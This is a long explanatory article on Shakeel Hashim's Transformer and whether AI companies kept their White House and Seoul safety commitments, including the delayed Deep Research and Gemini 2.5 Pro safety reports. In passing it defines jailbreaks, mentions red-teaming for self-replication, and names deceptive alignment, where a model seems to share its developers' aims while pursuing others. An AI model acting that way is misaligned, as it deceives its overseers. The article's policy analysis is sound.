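# Shakeel Hashim on whether AI labs keep their safety commitments

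## Hashim, Transformer and the promises the companies made

Shakeel Hashim is a journalist who founded and edits Transformer, an online publication about AI policy. Since 2024, he and his colleagues have compared what AI companies promised governments about safety with what the companies did. Most of that work concerns two sets of promises. The first is the White House commitments, which leading AI companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. The second is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in May 2024 and four more joined later.

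Both are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law enforces. A company that breaks one risks only that somebody outside will notice and object, so it matters who is watching and exactly what the companies promised.

### Hashim and his publication

Hashim was a journalist and editor at The Economist, the technology news site Protocol and the financial news service Finimize, according to Transformer's About page. He was also head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. It promotes a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has put much of its money and effort into reducing risks from AI. He is now also on the leadership team of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that publishes Transformer and trains and funds reporters who cover AI.

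The newsletter began as a private weekly summary of AI news, which Hashim sent for about a year to several hundred people in government, academia and nonprofits. He opened it to everyone in May 2024. The first public issue of Transformer went out the week before the Seoul summit, which it listed among the coming events. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2025), he said he wanted the weekly digest to be comprehensive and quick to read, and his own reporting and analysis to draw attention to things he thought people were neglecting.

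In Transformer's launch post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated" and wrote that AI needs regulation and its powerful players need more scrutiny. He held this view before Transformer had reported on any broken promise, so his later argument for binding law did not start from an undecided position. He also declared his conflicts of interest in the post. He had advised many AI safety organisations on communications and had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his position at Tarbell depended partly on money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work and advocacy. He added that neither Tarbell nor Open Philanthropy controlled what he wrote, but that "the potential for bias is there".

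Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's other backers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders do not choose or review stories, and the publication takes no advertising. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, though the rules do not require anyone to disclose a friendship. Reporters must put criticisms to a company before publication and fairly reflect its answer.

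OpenAI has complained about Tarbell's funding sources. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* covered the complaint in December 2025. In response, Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said that a "strict firewall" separates the funders from its fellows' work, and he accused OpenAI of trying to discredit reporting whose findings it had not addressed. The dispute was mainly about fellows Tarbell places in other newsrooms, but the same money supports Transformer. That funding is a fair reason to check Transformer's claims, many of which are easy to check because they concern whether a company had published a particular document by a particular date.

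Transformer publishes other writers as well as Hashim. In late 2024 he wrote most of the articles himself, and Lynette Bye wrote others. The following year he announced that the mostly one-person newsletter was becoming a team. Jasper Jackson is managing editor, Celia Ford and Veronica Irwin are reporters, and Jamie Condliffe edits opinion pieces from outside contributors. By August 2026 the weekly briefing could appear without Hashim's byline, as *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) did. Transformer encourages its staff to put forward their own views, so a judgement it publishes belongs to whoever signed the article.

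### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first set of promises, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. That month, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

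| Commitments | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House, first round | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House, second round | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House, third round | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul, at the summit | 21 May 2024 | Already White House signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. New: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
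| Seoul, later signatories | 7 February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the original text, with eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. The first is on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Companies promised to do this with their own staff and with independent experts, for all major public releases of models within scope. The testers were to give significant attention to five areas:

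- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Another promise was to reward outsiders who find and report flaws in AI systems. Companies agreed to set up bug bounties, contests or prizes for their systems, or to add them to bounty programmes they already ran. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, research societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

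The sixth promise, on public reporting, is the one Transformer has relied on most in its coverage of individual models. Companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them
- significant limits in the model's performance that affect what it is suitable for
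- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy

Outsiders can check this promise more easily than the other seven. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it is the only one of the eight in which companies agreed to make the relevant information public. Anyone can see that a report is missing, whereas a company could protect its model weights very well without telling anyone how. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies carried out any of the eight promises.

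The administration's 2023 text called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the promises, did not survive the change of administration, but Wang and colleagues say the promises did.

### The Seoul commitments

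The British and South Korean governments secured the second set. It covered companies that had made no promises to the White House, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, and focused on severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which begins with each company's promise to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. How many companies did so is disputed.

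Companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they chose them. They would also describe how they planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

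That last promise goes well beyond the White House text, which includes testing and reporting but no commitment to stop. It attracted the most attention at the time. It appears near the top of the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), next to comments from the signatories and outside experts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise there but wrote that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

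In the Seoul text, companies also affirmed a list of existing best practices that closely tracks the eight White House promises, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses. They then promised to be transparent with the public about how they were carrying out their risk assessments and the rest of their frameworks, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate.

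Finally, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" mean that a company does not have to let a body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing organisation, examine a model before launch. A company that involved nobody from outside could meet the commitment by saying so.

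### What the two kinds of document contain

The companies promised two kinds of document, and much of Transformer's reporting is about whether one or the other exists. One is the safety report, which describes a single model. Companies usually call it a model card or a system card and publish it when the model comes out. It mainly contains test results, including those from dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack. Transformer noted in March 2025 that recent safety reports had contained worrying evidence of what some models could do.

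A safety framework is a standing policy that covers a company's models in general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI tests its models against this threshold and promises not to deploy any that reach it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A second threshold, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. These models require safeguards during development as well.

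In the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. The Seoul promise called for both, so a company that has published a framework has not necessarily kept that promise.

The two documents also depend on each other. A safety report shows how a model scored, but readers need the framework to know what score would have stopped the launch. People outside the company also need the report to tell whether it ran the tests its framework describes.

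### Where the wording leaves room for dispute

The reporting clause is hard to apply to some launches because the text never defines "significant". A company's new flagship model surely counts, but it is less clear whether a cheaper version of the flagship does, or an upgrade under the same name, or a product that combines an existing model with new tools.

"Frontier" causes more trouble because it has three definitions. In July 2023 the White House promises applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the second-round text from September, applied them instead to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The Seoul definition covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. If a company in third place releases its best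 model yet and the model still trails its rivals, the September wording covers that release but the Seoul wording does not, and neither does the July wording, at least if the frontier moves as the industry does.

The frontier in the July text may not move as models improve. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (July 2023) took the clause to mean models more powerful than any then on the market. On that reading, practically every later flagship is in scope, since all of them outperform GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Hashim's argument about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not depend on this reading. He pointed out that Google itself had called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", which would put it in scope under any of the definitions. For less advanced models, whether the commitment applies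 can depend on which definition is used.

The word "release" is also ambiguous. AI companies often let the public use a model for weeks or months under a label such as "experimental" or "preview" before they declare general availability, the full release. If a preview counts as a public release, the report is due for the preview. Otherwise, a company can let millions of people use a model without publishing a report and still say it has broken no promise.

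The clause also sets no deadline. Companies promised reports for their releases but didn't specify whether they would publish them before, on or after the release date. The introduction to the July 2023 text suggests early publication. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and says this duty includes publishing test results. This is probably the more natural reading, since a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use a model. But the introduction is not one of the eight numbered promises, and a company that publishes a report a month after a release can argue that the clause gives no date.

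The later safety frameworks have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve of them, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. The Seoul text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve", provided the companies announce the changes publicly and give their reasons. A company can therefore publicly weaken its framework and argue that it has followed the agreed procedure.

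Transformer has used three kinds of evidence to judge what the companies did with this latitude. It has published reviews covering several companies, based on interviews, policy documents and scores. It has reported on individual launches, checking which safety documents were public when people could first use a model. It has also examined companies' own accounts of policies they changed or dropped. In these cases the company does not deny the change, and the dispute is over whether its reasons are good enough.

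## Reviews across companies: interviews, policy documents and scores

### One year after the White House commitments

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* appeared in 2024, a year after the first seven companies made those promises. It drew on interviews and public information about the companies' safety programmes, gave no scores, and described adherence as "patchy". Hashim may not have written it, since Transformer had other writers at the time. The author disclosed beneath the article that their partner worked at Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds its most advanced models. The article criticises Google, among others, but is harsher on OpenAI. Transformer's current rule on reporters' spouses requires more than disclosure.

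Much of the review relies on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. He told Transformer that the companies had repeatedly failed to meet their commitments. Transformer reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the models themselves, even though the commitment covered them. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five areas the White House text singled out for red-teaming.

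A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be considered a precursor. This has some merit, because a model that can't break into other computers unaided would probably struggle to spread to them. But the White House text lists self-replication and cyberattacks separately, so a company that tests only for cyberattacks has left out something it promised to examine.

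Stein-Perlman's judgement was milder than the article's headline. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that technically met the promise but excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse. He said the wording was so loose that even a scheme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

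Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, then its new flagship model, through in a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI did test the model, as it had promised, and the White House commitments set no minimum time for testing, so the episode is better evidence that the promise demanded little than that OpenAI broke it. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, said outsiders could not judge the companies' red-teaming because they did not know what the testers looked for or found.

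Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and because policymakers could watch possible rules being tried out. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president for public policy at Amazon, had recently called them a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. These defences are compatible with most of what Stein-Perlman said, since the promises could have been worth having in 2023 even if companies did little to carry them out. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, took roughly that position on voluntary testing. He did not think anyone could rely on it indefinitely, and said that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

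### Hashim on the Meta and Google DeepMind frameworks

By then the companies had made their second set of promises, in Seoul, and their safety frameworks were due when the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Hashim travelled to Paris and previewed the summit in *How to think about DeepSeek*, the weekly issue of Transformer published just before it. He called the guest list "pretty middling". He also cited Reuters reports that the Trump administration had stopped staff of the US AI Safety Institute from attending, and that the organisers were aiming for a non-binding statement of principles. He did not mention any government plan to check which companies had met the deadline.

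In the same issue, Hashim discussed two frameworks, including a new one from Meta. He welcomed a commitment he thought everyone had been waiting to hear from the company, that it would not release a model externally if tests showed the model would give significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. The limit mattered more at Meta than it would have elsewhere because Meta had built its AI strategy on publishing model weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after its weights are published.

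He objected that the framework considered only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left out the risks of a model acting autonomously. He also objected that its thresholds were hard to reach. A model had to "uniquely enable execution" of a threat scenario and have every capability the scenario required. A model that made an attack much easier might therefore still fall below the threshold if the attacker could have managed with other tools, or if the model lacked one of the necessary skills. Hashim agreed with Claudia Wilson of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that this was very weak.

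Google DeepMind had updated an existing framework. Hashim pointed to its longer section on deceptive alignment, the risk that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. He also noted a clause saying that Google's adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on" whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less unless everyone uses them. Hashim read the clause as a "cry for regulation", and thought it was about as strong a one as any company was likely to make.

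That reading is generous, and the clause also supports a harsher one. In Seoul, Google promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold. That promise makes no exception for what rivals do, and Google had now added one. Both readings still lead to Hashim's preference for law, because a rule that binds every company addresses the problem of less careful rivals and stops companies from using them as an excuse. Hashim also quoted support from Anca Dragan, who works on safety at Google DeepMind. Speaking for herself at a conference, she had said "I want society to tell me" which tests and thresholds to use, because she did not want to choose them.

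These few lines in a weekly digest covered only two of the companies that had signed, so they could not show how many of the others had kept the promise.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tried to answer that question with its Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project considered the thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

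More companies pass a looser test, whether they have published any framework at all. METR's December 2025 list has twelve companies: ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. Meta and xAI pass this test but failed the stricter one. Six original signatories were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), reports that both still lacked a full framework in mid-2026.

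The claim that most companies kept the Seoul promise is true only if publishing a document is enough, whether or not it contains what the companies said it would. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, people were already paying almost no attention to what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. Public discussion was mostly about whether a company had a safety plan at all.

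### Four attempts at scoring

Researchers have since read the documents much more closely. In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. For SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Including the Midas tracker and the *AI Safety Index*, there are now four sets of scores.

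| Study | What it graded | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 indicators from the White House text | OpenAI, 83.3% | Mean 53.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| The Midas Project | 16 original Seoul signatories | Anthropic, B- | Not given | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
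| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies on 37 indicators | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral, F |

The percentages are not comparable because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had done what they told the White House they would do. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a standard no AI company had promised to meet. A company could keep every promise it made and still score badly on Stelling and colleagues' criteria.

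### Where the scores agree with Transformer

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most useful for checking Transformer's 2024 review because it covers the same promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

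Their results support what Transformer said about self-replication. They found no evidence that Meta red-teamed for it, and the testing framework Microsoft described did not cover it. Amazon lost the same point for the same reason. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk on the White House list.

Fergusson's complaint about secrecy also holds for most companies. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also serves as marketing, but only five published results of adversarial testing. Five reported safety evaluations that met the study's standard. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia were among those that fell short because their published tests did not cover weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for both, so his complaint was too sweeping in their case, at least by the end of the year.

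The two reviews conflict on bug bounties. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because they read a 2023 company document as expanding its bounty to include model issues. Transformer had reported that the bounty excluded them. The document predates Transformer's article, so a later change of policy does not obviously explain the difference. The disagreement over Google and Meta is easier to resolve. Each earned a point for including AI systems in an existing bounty, while Stein-Perlman objected to the flaws those bounties excluded, which the indicator did not measure. Even on this lenient test, bounties were one of the weakest areas, with an average score of 34.4% and eight companies on zero.

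Stein-Perlman's view that most companies technically met most commitments fits the first seven signatories, which averaged 69%. But it overstates how well the later ones did, at least on the public evidence. Of the nine companies that signed in September 2023 or later, only IBM scored above 50%.

### Silence and inaction

A company could score zero in this study because it did nothing, or because it did the work but published nothing about it. The second is a serious possibility because seven of the eight promises did not require companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies that make commitments so publicly should also publish proof that they kept them.

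The problem is worst in the lowest-scoring area, the protection of model weights from theft. The average there is 17% in the study's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The figures differ because the detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default, since it does not develop frontier models, while the lower figure counts it as a zero. Both averages are very low, but a company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it guards its weights. MIT Technology Review put questions to the first seven signatories in 2024, and six replied. It found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had done work they had not documented in public or had described their work to a journalist more favourably than the documents would justify.

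High scores can also be misleading. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2%, but half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 83.9%, which was still the best result for any commitment.

Companies have less excuse for silence in a framework, because it is a public document, but Stelling and colleagues' scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. A firm may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, or it may ignore an impressive one. The scores do show how little a published framework can commit a company to. Cohere counts as having published one, and it scored 8%.

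The low marks partly reflect how young the field is. To separate that from lack of effort, the researchers calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where matching the best peers would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored nothing for internal audit. In risk analysis, the best practices combined would earn only 28%, which makes it more plausible that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

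This study also bears most directly on Hashim's reading of the two frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry, and that most use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. They also found that every company's plans for dealing with a loss of control over AI were badly underdeveloped. Hashim had faulted Meta for leaving out autonomy, but the rivals that included it mostly described research they hoped to do.

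### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's review is the broadest. Seven outside experts graded companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The indicators had no fixed weights, and each expert graded only the areas they knew. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

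Those grades do not count broken promises. Only one of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, and others cover matters such as military contracts and protections for whistleblowers. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Not answering the institute's survey also lowers a company's grade, because responding is one of the indicators. Four of the nine companies did not reply. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

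The index is also less independent of the other evidence than it looks. Its own panel did the grading, but it took its framework indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI, and part of its record of safety research from Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch. The institute also campaigns on the subject it is grading and helps to fund Transformer's publisher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by warning that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Agreement between Transformer and the index is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between Transformer and Wang and colleagues, who worked at universities and built their own scoring system from the White House text.

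The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do, much as Google DeepMind had done in the clause Hashim noticed in February 2025. This is the review's most important finding for Hashim's argument, and it is based on changes to the companies' published policies rather than on anyone's grades.

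## Models released without safety reports

### OpenAI's Deep Research

Checking a company's promises about a single model launch can be much simpler than grading a framework, because you only need to see whether a safety report exists on the day people can start using the model. In February 2025, Hashim noticed that OpenAI had released Deep Research without one.

Deep Research is an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a long report on what it finds. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3, a model it had not yet released, and on 2 February opened it to customers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a record score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects, but at first did not mention safety testing.

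When Hashim asked OpenAI about this for Transformer, the company said it had tested the underlying model and checked whether web browsing increased the risk. It did not plan to publish a full model card until the product was generally available. Hashim objected that a $200 subscription was apparently "enough of a barrier to warrant skipping normal safety protocols". If OpenAI's account was accurate, though, it had done the testing and skipped only publication.

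The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI and obtained a formal statement, which the company added to its launch post on 3 February. In it, OpenAI rated the model's risk as "Medium" and promised a system card when it opened Deep Research to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. According to Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI believed it had to report on a model released to Plus users, free users or outside developers, but not on one released only to Pro users. Mowshowitz thought this went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accepted the case for releasing products in stages but did not accept that "anything goes" for a product priced at $200 a month.

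OpenAI's distinction has little support in the White House text, which covers "public releases" and does not mention price. A high price limits the number of users, but anyone could buy the subscription, and one subscription is enough for a person planning an attack.

The report came out on 25 February, 23 days after the product launched to Pro users. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) confirms that the company ran safety tests before that launch, and adds that it did more before widening the release. It rates the model as medium risk in all four of the categories OpenAI then tracked, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI's rules allowed a launch, and this was the first OpenAI model to reach it in cybersecurity.

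### Hashim's case against Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Three days later Hashim made it the lead story in Transformer, writing that the release "breaks promises Google made to the US government". He made two arguments, one with stronger evidence than the other.

Hashim first argued that Google had broken its promise to the White House to publish a report on every significant new model in scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in scope, based on Google's own claims about its performance. Yet Google had published no report of any kind on it, and the model's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Anyone could check these facts, and Google never disputed that the report was missing. The argument's only gap is that Hashim assumed the report was due at release, although the reporting clause sets no deadline.

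Hashim also wrote that without the report, outsiders had no idea whether Google had run any safety evaluations or whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to release. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, so it might have been at least as dangerous. Hashim did not claim that the model was this dangerous or that Google had skipped the tests.

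He was less careful when he called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". On 28 March he could not know whether Google had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing alarming, which would have made the release secretive but not reckless. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Wired had just reported that Google had a record of rushing product reviews. He also noted Wired's report that the company's trust and safety teams had since added new roles.

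Hashim had asked Google DeepMind for comment but had received no reply when he published. In the same issue, he told readers that Transformer would be on break until late April, so other outlets reported most of what happened next.

### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" | 0 |
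| 28 March | Hashim reports that there is no safety report | 3 |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that it is still missing | 15 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds results of dangerous-capability evaluations | 34 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report | About 90 |
| 29 August | 60 UK lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its promises | 157 |

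Fortune's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, by Nolan and Kahn (2025), reached the same conclusion as Hashim about the White House promise. It also cited a 2023 G7 code of conduct, which Google had agreed to follow and which contains a similar promise to report on models. In Seoul, companies had agreed to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing their models. Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, a question Hashim had not raised, and Google did not answer.

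The model card of 16 April ended Google's silence but satisfied few of the critics. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". In Fortune's follow-up, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, by Kahn and Nolan (2025), he pointed out that the six-page document lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. He suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back the results until every user had access to the model.

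Other researchers made similar complaints. Peter Wildeford, whose comments appear in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), said the card contained too little to check whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside noted that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

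The results came out on 28 April. The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes them, along with some new results for an updated model. They answer Hashim's question about biological weapons. The model gave accurate and detailed technical information, which could lower some barriers for an attacker with few resources, but it did not consistently enable anyone to complete the hardest stages. Google concluded that the model was below the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards.

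Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the dangerous level on cyberattacks. It reached an "alert threshold", a lower score that Google uses as an early warning that a model may soon reach that level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The delayed report, published when the model had been in public use for almost five weeks, therefore contained one finding that mattered to security officials.

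PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, took up the case in June and organised a protest. Its British branch then gathered signatures from 60 members of Parliament of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. In a letter of 29 August, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it.

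### How Google defended itself

Google gave at least four answers over the five months, and they fit the promises to different degrees.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release, through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". The later model card uses nearly the same terms for tests during training and for checks by staff outside the development team. In the card, Google describes the dangerous-capability evaluations separately and explains that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. It is therefore plausible that Google ran many safety tests before 25 March but had not completed the ones Hashim was most worried about. Even so, the commitment in the White House clause is to publish a report, which a statement to a journalist does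 not fulfil.

The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, uses feedback to improve them, and publishes the model card when the finished product launches. But this release was not very limited. TIME found that Google had, days earlier, opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Neither set of promises makes an exception for experimental products, and it is hard to see how a free product with that many users is not a public release.

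Under this defence, a report is due only at general availability, so a company can also avoid ever having to publish one by never declaring a model generally available. Some experimental models never become finished products. Google lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro on its *Model cards* page, and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only". It did include some of the model's results in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card for comparison.

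By mid-April, Google was calling any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It had already published the short card, so it could say that a report existed. But the White House clause also calls for dangerous-capability results where it is responsible to disclose them. Google evidently thought disclosing them was responsible, since it published them twelve days after the card. Its denial was therefore much better supported on the report's content at the end of April than when Google made it.

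Google's last answer was its August response to the lawmakers. A spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that the other testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. The spokesperson's statement was true but omitted this timing, which the lawmakers would most have wanted to know.

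### Whether it was a breach, and whether it mattered

In an online discussion of the lawmakers' letter, one participant who follows AI safety closely argued that Google hadn't necessarily broken a promise. The Seoul text calls for companies to report publicly on what their models can do, but not specifically on the day of release.

Another participant answered by citing PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first report was so late and did not mention outside testers. It accuses Google of explicitly violating its promise to explain how governments are involved, because the company would not say even when journalists asked. The second charge is stronger, because Google could have met that promise with a single sentence, even an embarrassing one, but did not supply it until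 August.

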